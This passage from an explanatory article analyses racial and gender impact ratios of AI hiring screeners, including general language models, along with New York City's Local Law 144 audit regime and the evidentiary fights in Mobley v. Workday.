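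They measured accuracy by how well the scores predicted which candidates got an on-site interview, an offer or a job. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Accuracy | Lowest impact ratio by gender | Lowest impact ratio by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 |
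| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 |

For eight of the nine general models, at least one racial group had a ratio below 0.80, although no model received a name. Removing names does not guarantee similar selection rates.

However, the lowest ratio can be misleading about who fared badly. GPT-4o selected 76.6 percent of Asian candidates, 68.5 percent of white candidates, 65.9 percent of Black candidates and 59.3 percent of Native American candidates. Its ratio of 0.774 compares Native American candidates with Asian candidates (95 percent interval about 0.70 to 0.85). Black candidates had a ratio of 0.96 compared with white candidates. Picking the lowest of seven groups also exaggerates gaps when some groups are small, because a small group is more likely to have an unusually low rate by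 chance.

The study design cannot establish Anzenberg and colleagues' conclusion that the gaps come from bias inside the general models. The groups may have differed in experience or applied for different kinds of jobs, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot control who applies for what. A model might also have penalized wording or employers more common in one group. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have had to change the résumés, which they did not do.

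Match Score's results are better evidence that large racial gaps are avoidable. It predicted success more accurately than any general model while selecting racial groups at similar rates. But it was trained on earlier hiring data, whereas the general models received only instructions. "Success" meant that an employer had advanced the candidate, so a model could score well by copying employers' preferences. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings before deciding whom to advance, the ratings may have influenced those decisions and made Match Score look more accurate.

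The cutoff was also generous, with Match Score selecting more than 60 percent of candidates overall. The ratios might be quite different for an employer that interviews one applicant in ten.

### What New York City requires

Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers in New York City to publish impact ratios for some automated hiring tools. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year and reported selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and notify candidates before using the tool.

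If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure may not reflect how an employer uses the tool. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but 12 percent of one group and 6 percent of another reach the employer's cutoff for interviews. The published ratio would be 1.00, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.50.

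The law sets no minimum ratio, doesn't require an employer to act on a low one, and leaves out age and disability. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters weigh a score equally with other information can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply.

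Audits must normally use historical data, which are records from real use of the tool, and may pool records from several employers. An employer can rely on test data only when there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit, and the summary must include the reason and the source of the test data. A company about to use a tool for the first time could therefore use test data.

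The rule defines test data as data that are not historical, so invented résumés with swapped names seem to qualify. An impact ratio from such résumés would measure a cue effect, while a ratio from historical data would measure a disparity. Readers of an employer's website could easily confuse the two.

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports published up to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Sixteen percent of the reports included test data. In one audit, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores, and in another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate, so neither could show how the tool treated real people.

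At least one impact ratio fell below 0.80 in 53 percent of the audits. All of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. Small groups made some ratios unstable. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90.

Missing data were a bigger problem, since 83 percent of the audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of n applicants known to belong to a group, and x other applicants have no recorded group, then:

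s ÷ (n + x) ≤ group's possible selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

In the city's example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the Black selection rate is 0.84 times the white rate. The tool also assesses 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If it selected them all instead, the Black selection rate would be higher than the white rate.

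When Gerchick and colleagues made the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70 percent of the reported ratios could have been below 0.80. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28 percent.

The city has done little to check compliance. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city department had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the department has committed to adopting most of the state's recommendations.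 Better enforcement would produce more published audits, but it would not fill in missing data on applicants' race or sex.

### Mobley v. Workday and access to applicant records

A lawsuit can in principle force companies to hand over records that they would not publish. Mobley v. Workday, the most closely watched case about AI hiring tools, has shown how hard it can be to get such records. The case concerns AI screening in general, not only language models.

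Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have signaled his race. A name-swap audit would not test that argument if it kept Morehouse on every résumé or replaced it on all of them.

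The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, she reasoned that differences between individual employers do not defeat the initial case if a unified policy exists and statistics can prove its net disparate impact. More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to pursue claims on behalf of much larger groups.

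On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that employers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored, sorted or screened most of the people who joined the collective. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

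The most important ruling on access to records came on May 29, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain what Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided:

- Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it had a legal right to obtain those data on demand.
- Workday could keep its bias tests confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.
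- Workday did have to produce its own workforce reports and federal contractor records, because it uses the same AI tools as its customers.

The ruling depended largely on Workday's contracts, under which customers own their data, so a vendor with different contracts might have to produce more. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that employers may still have to supply applicant data under a subpoena. Some organizations had already responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to get the data from Workday, and Beeler encouraged the parties to work out the problem together.

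The plaintiffs can therefore sue one vendor over a tool that many employers use, but they may have to collect the records from the employers. An earlier order made those employers easier to find. In July 2025, Judge Lin told Workday to propose a timeline for identifying customers that had turned on the AI features, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*.

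The records the plaintiffs have obtained still have large gaps. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes. Having 15,000 people in the collective does not make up for these gaps. Workday also points out that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most people who join such a lawsuit did not get the job. A useful comparison would include successful applicants.

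### Evidence for disparate treatment and disparate impact

A name-swap audit suits a claim of disparate treatment because it can show that a screener would have scored the same person differently under another name. To be persuasive, the audit should use the employer's own system, instructions and cutoff. An employer can also use a well-powered audit in its defense, but only against the claim that names affected the scores.

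Selection rates are suitable evidence for a claim of disparate impact. CDF Labor Law notes that motive is irrelevant to such a claim, and that an employer could be liable even for a tool it adopted to increase diversity. A rule based on job qualifications can also exclude one group more often. Workday says its technology considers qualifications and not protected traits, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), but that doesn't answer a disparate-impact claim even if it is true.

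A plaintiff who shows a low impact ratio also has to trace the gap to a particular practice. If older people apply more often to employers that interview few applicants, their selection rate in pooled records will be lower even if every employer treats all ages alike. Comparing applicants for the same job avoids this problem. An employer could also run its stored applications through the hiring process with the AI feature turned off and check how much of the gap disappears.

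Name swaps can help explain a gap in selection rates. If an employer's ratio is 0.70 and stays there when every applicant gets the same name, the employer should look at what else affects the screener's choices. It could then change other parts of the application, such as the college or a gap in employment, and check whether the parts that affect those choices also predict performance on the job.

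Running several screeners on the same applications can help show whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, which is the last step of a disparate-impact case. Anzenberg and colleagues' study is more useful for this than for proving bias in general models. If an independent test confirmed that one screener predicted job performance as well as another with much smaller gaps between groups, an employer would struggle to justify using the other.

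The law someone sues under also affects which evidence counts. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reports. In those courts, an older applicant with clear evidence of unequal selection rates would still need to show disparate treatment. A name swap would help little, because résumés usually reveal age through graduation dates and length of experience. An auditor could change the dates, but taking 20 years of work off a résumé also changes the applicant's qualifications.
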